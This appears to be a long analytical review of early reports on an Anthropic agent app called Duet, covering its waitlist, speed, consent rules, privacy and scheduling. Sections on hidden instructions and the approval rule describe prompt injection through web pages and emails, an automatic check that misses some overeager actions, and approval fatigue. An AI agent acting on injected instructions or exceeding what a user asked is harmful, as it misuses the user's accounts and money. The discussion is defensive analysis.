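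It also helps that Nathan's tools have connectors. A county permit office or a small supplier may offer only a website with a login page. For someone who deals with them, an agent that avoids passwords is safer but less useful.

Tom Loosemore, who had built a connector between Claude and a service called WhenIsBins, also liked how polite Duet was. In *Duet is a polite agent*, Loosemore (2026) describes asking it about bin collections, although he knew Anthropic had aimed the app at work. He then asked how it had found the data. Duet had used his connector, which he had added to Anthropic's public directory a couple of days earlier.

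Loosemore doesn't say whether he had already connected WhenIsBins to his account. If he had, Duet picked the obvious tool from a short list. It would be much more impressive if Duet had found the two-day-old entry among thousands of others. His November 6 post covers only this question and the chat that followed, and it doesn't say whether the collection day was right. He calls Duet "forthcoming" but doesn't explain how he got access to it.

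Loosemore also had an advantage over most users, because he ran the service at the other end of the exchange and could check its logs. An ordinary user has little to go on except the language model's description of its own steps, which can be wrong.

Loosemore was pleased that Duet discloses what it is to websites. Every browser sends a line of text, called a user agent, that identifies the visiting software. Duet's browser adds "claude-agent" to that line, and Anthropic has published an explanation for site owners. Loosemore wants other agents, including Muse and Instinct, to do the same.

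An agent that identifies itself mostly benefits site owners, who can tell it from a person and decide how to treat it. It could have disadvantages for users. Site owners who don't want automated visitors can block Duet, and hostile ones could show it instructions that human visitors never see. Ticket sellers have fought automated buyers for years, so an agent that identifies itself may have trouble using their sites. There is no evidence that this slowed Vo's search for basketball tickets, but if it did, a better model wouldn't fix the problem.

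### Fast replies and slow errands

Nathan writes that he has "never seen Opus move this fast" in Claude's other apps. Vo waited so long for her tickets that she forgot she had asked. Both accounts can be accurate, because the two users were waiting for different things.

Nathan judged speed by how long he waited for a reply, while Vo judged it by how long an errand took to finish. Nathan complains that other assistants do unknown things in the background while he waits. Duet answers quickly even if it still has work to do. If an agent answers "I'll look" after three seconds and finds the tickets an hour later, it is fast by Nathan's standard but slow by Vo's.

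The quick reply is more useful to someone with many jobs. If a user has six jobs that take ten minutes each, an assistant that makes the user wait for each one takes an hour. An assistant that accepts a job and works on it in the background can start all six within a couple of minutes and, if it runs them side by side, finish them in less than fifteen minutes, though each job still takes ten. A user with one job gains only the reassurance that Duet has understood it.

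A quick reply can make a missing reminder a bigger problem. People waiting for an app to respond are often still looking at the screen when the answer arrives. Once an agent has said it is working on a task, they reasonably put the phone away and depend on the agent to remind them to come back.

Nathan suspects that Anthropic tuned something to make Duet so fast. Duet's short answers, which he lists as a separate virtue, may be part of the reason. A language model writes its text a piece at a time, so a 40-word reply takes roughly a tenth as long to write as a 400-word one. But Nathan says Muse and Dots keep their answers short too, so brevity can't be the whole reason Duet felt faster than they did. Sometimes Duet's whole reply is an emoji, which Nathan finds a delightful way of saying okay, whereas Muse gave a thumbs-up to nearly everything.

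Another possibility is that a smaller, quicker model writes the first reply and Opus 5.5 does the hard work. Pearl noticed at launch that Anthropic's wording doesn't rule this out. Users can't easily test this because, as Vonk notes, Duet doesn't let them choose a model.

The kind of work probably matters as well. A programming agent in a sandbox can run a test and learn within seconds whether its change works, and nobody is trying to keep it out. An agent looking for basketball tickets has to deal with slow pages, changing prices and sites that may block it, and it can't complete the purchase until the user approves.

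Both accounts could be right for either of two reasons. The users may only have been waiting for different things, in which case Nathan's programming jobs also took a long time to finish, but he didn't mind because he was busy with the next one. Or the kind of work may matter, in which case his jobs finished promptly and only errands on consumer websites are slow. He gives no times for finished jobs, so his post doesn't show which explanation is right. Anyone with access could find out in an afternoon by giving Duet several small code fixes and several ticket searches, and recording when it first replied to each and when it finished.

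### From programmers to café owners

Nathan admits that the way he works probably makes Duet a better fit for him than for others, and that Muse might suit some people better. Both he and Loosemore have technical skills that most of Anthropic's intended customers lack. Nathan sorts repositories and sandboxes, and Loosemore publishes connectors and can read server logs.

Both men also chose to write about Duet, and someone who tried the app briefly and found it dull would be much less likely to do so. Their two posts therefore can't show what share of users like Duet, even among programmers.

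An experienced user's complaints are more likely than his praise to apply to other users. If a man who has tried half a dozen agents can't see a running thread, a café owner won't see it either, and may have more trouble working out what went wrong. Nathan could tell that an agent lacked access to a repository, and he had a theory about why. If a QuickBooks link failed in the same way, the owner might get a morning brief that listed no overdue invoices and assume everyone had paid.

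The praise depends more on who is giving it. Channels solve the problem of having too many agents, and a florist who has never used an agent doesn't have that problem. But in one respect a florist could gain more than Nathan. He says that he already arranged his agents in much this way, and that people could build something similar with "ducttape and API credits", meaning improvised code and paid access to a model. Most business owners couldn't build it, so a ready-made app might be their only way to get it.

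Nathan thinks Dots is still the best at spoken conversation. He calls Duet's voice mode "glorified speech-to-text", meaning that it types out what the user says instead of holding a conversation. This is tolerable for a developer at a keyboard but might matter much more to an owner who spends the day driving between three cafés. Cherny, who works at Anthropic, evidently finds it adequate on his walks.

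## Criticism based on Duet's published rules

Anyone could read Duet's rules without an invitation, and one critic had reviewed them about an hour and a half after the first launch report. The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic Says Claude Duet Waits for Your Approval* (2026) is a machine-written audit judged by Anthropic's own Claude Opus 5. The site discloses that Anthropic bills it for the model. That is reason for caution about its opinions, but its main points rest on Anthropic's documents, which readers can check.

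The audit followed the links in the safety section of Anthropic's announcement and did not find the name "Duet" in the four documents about safeguards or on the page for Opus 5.5. The audit acknowledges that companies often cite a general design, and that documents written before Duet existed could hardly have named it. But the name's absence does mean that any test results in them come from other products.

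Anthropic had promised details of Duet's own design "in the coming days" and published them. By October 26, Pogorelec was reporting on a full safety article about Duet. Its publication resolved the complaint about missing documents, but not the questions about where the approval rule applies.

### Where the approval rule stops

Duet needs its user's consent for messages, payments, signatures and deletions, and an automatic check screens every action. Anthropic has described the consent rule more loosely elsewhere. It wrote in the announcement that Duet "checks with you before it acts on your behalf", which could cover almost anything an agent does. It wrote on its product page that Duet "waits for your ok when it matters", which leaves open who decides what matters. The Stochastic Parrot counted four different descriptions of what the rule covers.

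Anthropic also writes in the announcement that "actions are approved by our auto mode classifier", the automatic check. So "approved" sometimes means approved by the user and sometimes by software. This wording makes it easier to forgive Dotson for mixing the two up at launch.

The line matters because both the software and the user check a payment, while only the software checks an action that needs no consent. Anthropic first described the software check in a post about Claude Code. The Stochastic Parrot cited that post's finding that the check missed 17% of real "overeager" actions, in which the agent did more than the user had asked. In the same post, Anthropic cautions against using the check in place of careful human review when the stakes are high.

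The 17% miss rate is the share of overeager actions that the check fails to stop, not the share of all actions that go wrong. Suppose Duet takes 1,500 actions a month for a café owner without asking first, and six of them are overeager. At that rate, the check would stop five and miss one. The missed action might be a pointless calendar entry or a changed delivery address that sends the week's milk to the wrong café. Duet's rate could also be quite different, since a programming agent mostly edits code, while Duet works with email and business records.

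Payroll shows how the rule divides up an ordinary job. Suppose the café owner asks Duet to prepare two weeks' pay for 14 staff.

| Step | Does the owner have to approve it? |
| --- | --- |
| Read the timesheets | No |
| Enter the hours in the payroll software | No |
| Ask a barista about a missing shift | Yes, or perhaps only if the message is sensitive |
| Pay the staff | Yes, if Duet may do it at all |

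Suppose Duet misreads one barista's 28 hours as 38. At $18 an hour, that adds $180 to a payroll of about $14,000. The automatic check probably won't flag this, because the owner asked Duet to enter the hours. The owner sees a total about 1% too high and approves it. The approval request lets them decide whether to pay, but to catch an error made three steps earlier, they would have to compare 14 lines with 14 timesheets, which is much of the work they had handed over.

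The last row is uncertain because Duet can make payments with consent but can never transfer money between bank accounts. Payroll moves money from the employer's account to the employees' accounts, so it could count as either a payment or a transfer. Anthropic presumably meant the ban to cover transfers between the owner's own accounts, but an owner would still want to know before payday whether Duet can run payroll.

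Messages are the other uncertain case. Egbon (2026) warned Engadget's readers in *Claude can help manage your email inbox*, published in September before Duet existed, that letting Claude send email without their approval could cause problems. Duet follows that advice if every message needs consent. If only "potentially sensitive" ones do, Duet or another piece of software presumably decides which messages are sensitive. An email telling a supplier "we can be flexible on the price" contains no private information, but it could cost the café more than a leaked phone number would.

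### How much reviewing is left

If the rule covered more actions, the owner would have more requests to read. The newsletter Resilient Cyber discussed this problem when Anthropic introduced the automatic check for Claude Code, and concluded that human approval was not working as a meaningful safeguard. By Anthropic's figures, users had approved 93% of Claude Code's permission requests.

The 93% figure is weaker evidence of approval fatigue than it looks. If 93 out of 100 requests are fine, a careful user will approve those 93, but a careless user could also approve 93 by refusing seven at random. To tell them apart, Anthropic would have to know how many harmful requests people approved. Still, Anthropic itself attributed the pattern to approval fatigue, and it knows more about those users than anyone else does.

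Fatigue could also get worse as Duet gets better. Suppose an owner sees 25 requests a day and one in 500 is wrong. They will see a wrong one about every 20 days, after approving several hundred good ones. If Duet improves until only one in 5,000 is wrong, a wrong one will appear about every 200 days, and the owner will have even less reason to read carefully.

Some purchases need two approvals. Suppose the café's grinder breaks and Duet finds the part at a shop the owner has never used. Duet must ask before it creates an account there and again before it pays, and consent given last week doesn't count for either. The two requests do serve different purposes, since the first lets the owner decide whether the shop should have the café's details and the second lets them decide whether the final price is right.

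The second request can't arrive until the owner has answered the first. If it expires after eight minutes, like the one in Anthropic's sample thread, an owner who is serving customers, misses the alert and looks at their phone every half hour has only about a 27% chance of seeing it in time. For a $30 part, the owner might have been quicker buying it themselves. An expiry time is still sensible, since prices change and nobody should approve a forgotten payment by accident.

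Anthropic's answer is that it will keep adjusting how often Duet asks. That is reasonable but doesn't remove the problem. Asking less often leaves more decisions to the automatic check, which misses things, while asking more often sends more requests to an owner who may have stopped reading them.

### Mail and business records

Some of the privacy criticism was general. The Italian technology site Punto Informatico complained in its headline that Duet was yet another AI agent with access to personal data. CBS News accompanied its launch report with a video about the risks of trusting personal agents with money and data. Both concerns apply equally to Muse and Dots, because any agent needs permission to read an inbox in order to sort it.

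A more specific concern is that Duet still remembers data from an app after the user disconnects it. Suppose a freelance bookkeeper stops working for a client and disconnects the client's QuickBooks account. To clear what Duet remembers of the books, the bookkeeper has to either reset Duet's memory or delete their own account. A reset presumably also erases useful facts about other clients, and deleting the account removes everything, according to Pogorelec.

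Anthropic has a stronger answer on credentials. Duet can't see passwords, browser cookies or sign-in tokens, which show a service that the user has already logged in. A separate service adds the token when Duet makes a request, so someone who tricks Duet can't get it to reveal one. This protects the token, but Duet can still misuse an account while it has access.

The filter for sensitive information covers some of that gap by checking what Duet sends out. It should be good at detecting card numbers but may be less likely to catch an ordinary salary spreadsheet addressed to the wrong Elena, so the owner has to check the recipient's name on the approval request. Anthropic admits that the filter makes mistakes, but Pogorelec reports no error rate.

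### Hidden instructions

Anthropic calls prompt injection one of the most significant security challenges for browser agents and treats every web page they visit as a possible source of attack. In its account of trustworthy agents, it expects the risk to grow as businesses give agents more important work.

Duet's regular checks also increase its exposure to attack. An attacker who plants instructions on a web page has to wait for an agent to visit, but anyone who knows an email address can send a message to an agent that reads the inbox.

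The closest thing to a measured rate for Duet comes from another Anthropic product, the browser extension Claude in Chrome. Anthropic reports that attacks on it succeeded less than 0.08% of the time in internal tests with an older model, Opus 4.8. If the same rate held for Duet, a malicious email sent to 50,000 users could still fool the agent up to 40 times. The resulting actions would then have to pass the automatic check, and the user would have to approve any payment or sensitive message. Real attackers can also invent methods that the tests didn't cover.

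Anthropic relies on an outside firm's attacks before launch and on its bug bounty program, which pays people who report flaws. These are better evidence than the company's word alone. But tests of Duet's infrastructure mainly show whether someone can break into the system, and an email can mislead Duet without a break-in.

### The browser out of view

Dotson reported at launch that users can't watch Duet's browser. If so, they depend on its task list, which is useful for following progress but is unlikely to show a mistake that Duet hasn't noticed.

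Suppose Duet picks the wrong type of health permit from a menu, and it costs $640, the same as the right one. The approval request shows the right county and the right amount, so the owner approves the payment. Someone watching the browser might have noticed the mistake.

Few owners would watch Duet work live, since they gave it the job to avoid doing it themselves. A recording might be more useful, especially in a dispute with a supplier, but it would also create another store of private information. The automatic check in Anthropic's browser tools already raises this issue, because it has access to the latest screenshot and Anthropic can keep a copy.

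### Every few hours

Duet's periodic checks limit how quickly it can react. If it checks exactly every three hours and an email is equally likely to arrive at any moment, the email waits 90 minutes on average and three hours at most. If a customer needs an answer within an hour, Duet has a one-in-three chance of seeing the request within that hour.

Shorter gaps use more compute because at every check the model presumably has to read its instructions and some of what it remembers about the user before it can judge anything new. In the table, this uses one unit per check, and reading the day's new messages uses 16 units however Duet divides them up. The units are invented to illustrate the trade-off.

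| Time between checks | Checks a day | Average wait | Longest wait | Units used a day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 hours | 8 | 90 minutes | 3 hours | 24 |
| 1 hour | 24 | 30 minutes | 1 hour | 40 |
| 15 minutes | 96 | 7.5 minutes | 15 minutes | 112 |

Cutting the average wait from 90 minutes to 7.5 would use almost five times as much of the allowance. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic described the same trade-off, but the article gives no figures. The extra checks might be worth it for a florist who seldom chats with Claude, but a consultant who uses Claude all day could run out of allowance by the afternoon.

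Cheaper models ease the problem. With the invented units, subscribers could get hourly checks for the old price of checks every three hours, if Anthropic passed on all of a saving like the 40% it reports for Opus 5.5.

Another solution is for the agent to start work when another program notifies it of an event, as Anthropic describes in its guide for developers. An agent that started work for every email would hardly keep anyone waiting, but an owner who gets 120 emails a day would pay for 120 runs, many of them for newsletters.

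Every labeled Duet "always-on." Anthropic writes in the same guide that an agent described this way "is not actually 'always on'" and spends most of its time asleep. Duet fits that definition, but most readers won't know it and could reasonably expect an always-on assistant to notice an urgent email when it arrives.

The label is fair for work the user has already assigned, which continues in the cloud when the phone is off. It is misleading for watching an inbox, because Duet checks every few hours instead of reacting as soon as a message arrives. Anthropic's line that Duet "goes quiet until something needs you" has a similar problem, since Duet may stay quiet for hours after something needs the user.

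## How the waitlist limited what could be learned

Anyone could learn from Anthropic's rules that an urgent email might wait hours for Duet's next check, but a writer needed an invitation to find out whether Duet then recognized the email as urgent.

### Who had used Duet

| Group | Who | Account published | How they got access |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's staff and testers | Cherny, Ahuja, Mya | October 21 | Through the company |
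| Reviewers with access at launch | Vo, Every | October 21 | Unclear |
| Users who wrote later | Nathan, Loosemore | October 29 and November 6 | Neither says |
| People who could not get in | Vonk | October 27 | No access from the Netherlands |

Vo and Every published on the day the waitlist opened, so they probably didn't get access through it. Nathan, who writes fig.blue, and Loosemore may each have come in through the waitlist or had Duet from the first day, and their publication dates don't show which.

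For the first week, the accounts of actual use came from people close to Anthropic and from two professional reviewers. Nathan's account, published eight days after the launch reports, is the earliest from someone who may have been an ordinary subscriber.

The entry terms probably also favored people who already liked AI agents. A developer who already paid for Claude and used it every day could join the waitlist at no extra cost, but a florist without a plan would have had to buy one, for $20 a month or more, with no guarantee of an invitation.

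### Jeroen Vonk's substitute

Vonk, who writes the site SparkOne, wanted almost exactly what Anthropic had announced. "I just can't use it," he wrote on October 27, and outlined a plan to rebuild Duet from parts of Claude he already had.

Vonk's version centers on a single Claude Code session that he keeps open and controls from his phone. Five sub-agents work under it, one each for research, writing, AI news, innovation and wine. Each sub-agent is a file containing a description, instructions and a list of tools. When Vonk asks about a wine, the main agent passes the question to the wine sub-agent, which works on it separately and returns only the result.

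He already had a daily scan that made at most three suggestions. He planned to add wine and innovation to it and have it post in the main session in place of the morning brief. Scheduled tasks would replace Duet's periodic checks. For approvals, he would use Claude Code's permission settings and his own rule that nothing goes live without his consent.

Vonk acknowledges gaps in his setup. His computer has to stay on, whereas Duet runs in the cloud. His scan doesn't cover email or a calendar. His scheduled tasks can't determine when something is worth a message, so he has to write a rule for that.

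That last gap makes his project an interesting test. A rule such as "tell me when this wine costs less than €15" is easy to write, but nobody can list in advance every kind of email that will matter. If Vonk found after a month that his fixed rules had missed nothing important, Duet's judgment would be worth less to him than Anthropic suggests. The result wouldn't be much evidence about a business owner's inbox, though, because his version doesn't read email. In October he had a plan and expected to test it over the coming weeks.

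He wanted a sixth sub-agent that Duet doesn't offer. This "inventor," as he calls it, would study how he works and suggest what could be easier, such as a step he still does by hand. He found nothing in Duet's documentation about letting users define specialists like this.

He also found in his reading that only the user can mark a Duet task as done. Vo's ticket search stayed on her checklist, but it would have stayed there even if Duet had finished searching, so the entry alone doesn't show whether Duet was still looking.

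### Instructions for people still waiting

Bonifacic wrote Engadget's guide of October 31 for people in the queue.

Guides to Duet were probably corrected less than usual, because most of their readers couldn't open the app to check them. When a guide to a popular app names the wrong menu, readers notice within hours. It was still reasonable to prepare readers for an app they might get the following week.

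### Access to Muse and Dots

Meta and OpenAI had let in many more people, or at least made it clearer how to get in.

| Agent | Launched | Access |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Muse | September 8 | More than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set it up by October 21 |
| Dots | September 29 | Higher-priced plans at first, then $20-a-month subscribers from December 2 |
| Duet | October 21 | Invited US subscribers, from the $20 plan up |

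The Muse figure averages more than 230,000 new users a day over six weeks. At the daily usage rate Shao reported, roughly 2.5 million people could notice a fault the same day it appeared.

Muse has 10 million users, so even its rare faults get noticed. A fault that affects one user in 100,000 would affect about 100 of them. If Duet had 10,000 users, a number chosen only for illustration, there would be about a 10% chance that such a fault affected any of them. An affected user would then have to recognize the fault and write about it.

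Shopping is a good example. According to a Fortune headline from the day before Shao's article, demand for Muse was so high that Zuckerberg had to get the payments company Stripe to raise credit limits. People were evidently buying a lot through Muse, and some of them must have learned how well it shops. The evidence for how well Duet shops is Vo's search for basketball tickets.

OpenAI limited access to Dots by price. Fortune reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse...* (2026) that Dots took 64 days to reach subscribers paying $20 a month. Subscribers at that price were eligible for Duet from the start, but they also needed an invitation. A skeptical reviewer could presumably get Dots in September by paying for a higher plan, but paying Anthropic more did not guarantee access to Duet.

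A large number of users doesn't guarantee good evidence. Most people who set up an agent never write about it, and readers would learn more about Duet's judgment from one careful month-long diary than from a thousand app-store ratings.

### What the waitlist probably changed

Nobody has compared reviews of Duet with and without a waitlist, so the waitlist's effects on the verdicts can only be inferred. The most likely effect is that fewer people tested Duet, and so fewer wrote about it.

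The waitlist probably shortened the trials as well, because people invited in later waves had less time before public interest faded. But short trials are common even for products that are easy to get, because reviewers want to publish while a product is news. Vo, for example, reviewed Muse after only a few hours with it.

Vo, Every's staff, Nathan and Loosemore all knew a good deal about AI agents or the software they connect to. An invitation-only preview tends to attract such people, but they also write most of the reviews of products that anyone can use. Vo also reviewed Muse, for example. And any householder could have asked Loosemore's question about bin collections.

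The gap in evidence from teams is due more directly to Anthropic's terms, because Duet wasn't available on the Team or Enterprise plans. Some problems appear only when colleagues use an agent together. For example, two café managers might each connect Duet to the same customer inbox. If both agents draft a $30 refund for the same wrong order and each manager approves one, the customer gets $60, even though each approval looks fine on its own.

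Two managers with their own Pro plans could have tried this in October, so the terms made such tests less likely but did not rule them out. The colleagues on Anthropic's Duet team use the app, but they built it and would know to look for a duplicate.

The waitlist kept people outside the United States from learning some things about Duet, but not others. The Stochastic Parrot lists the Chinese technology site 36Kr and South Korea's DigitalToday among the outlets that reported both the gap between checks and the use of the subscription's allowance. 36Kr also reported that users can't see Duet's browser. Anthropic had published these limits, so 36Kr could report them, and its readers learned more about them than Dotson's American readers did.

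They couldn't learn how Duet handles another country's language and paperwork. A Dutch bookkeeper, for instance, would want to know whether the filter for sensitive information recognizes a Dutch citizen service number in a Dutch email as reliably as it recognizes a Social Security number in an English one. Vonk could read about the filter but had no way to try it.

### Making allowances for a preview

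Nathan introduces his list of Duet's faults with "It's in beta, and definitely has some glitches." Readers may take this as a reason to discount the faults, and he may have meant it that way, since his overall verdict is favorable.

Duet's preview status is a fair excuse for some of the problems users reported. A thread that runs without appearing is almost certainly a bug, and Anthropic can fix it before a wider release. But Anthropic chose to have Duet wait hours between checks, and a finished version could easily keep the same schedule, so preview status is a poor excuse for the wait. Vo's missing reminder is harder to classify, because it may not have been a bug.

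Some people with access criticized Duet even though it was labeled a preview. Vo had access at launch, which a reviewer might want again for the next product, but she still reported the failed errand. Nathan listed the glitches he encountered in the same post where he predicted that Duet would become the standard design for chatbots.

The people who chose to wait may also be biased. Someone who joins a waitlist for an app already expects to like it, and after a week of waiting may be more willing to forgive a slow search. The wait may also have the opposite effect, raising their hopes so much that the app disappoints them. Nathan, who hadn't wanted to like Duet, fits neither pattern.

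### The position in mid-November

Anthropic described the preview as "starting with" American subscribers, which implied that others would follow. The company's release notes list no wider access or new Duet features between October 21 and November 12, 2026.

That omission is fairly good evidence that Duet hadn't reached a new plan or country by then, because Anthropic usually announces such expansions in the notes. It recorded there that Claude in Chrome, its browser extension, became available to all Max subscribers on November 24, 2025, and to every paid plan on December 18. However, it might not record another wave of invitations to people already on the waitlist.

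The entry for Duet says that Anthropic opened a research preview "for users on Pro and Max plans" but doesn't mention the waitlist or that the preview was limited to the United States. Subscribers in Canada who relied on it could have wrongly concluded that the app was available to them.

Anthropic did release related products in those weeks. On November 5 it began rolling out Personal Finance, a beta that lets American subscribers link their bank, credit card, loan and investment accounts to Claude and ask about their finances. The entry announcing it doesn't mention Duet, so it isn't evidence that Duet could use those accounts. On November 12 Anthropic began offering Claude Meetings, which takes notes in Google Meet calls, to Team and Enterprise customers, who didn't yet have access to Duet.

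Small fixes may never appear in the notes. Anthropic could have fixed the invisible threads the day after Nathan complained about them, and a subscriber invited in November might never have seen the problem.
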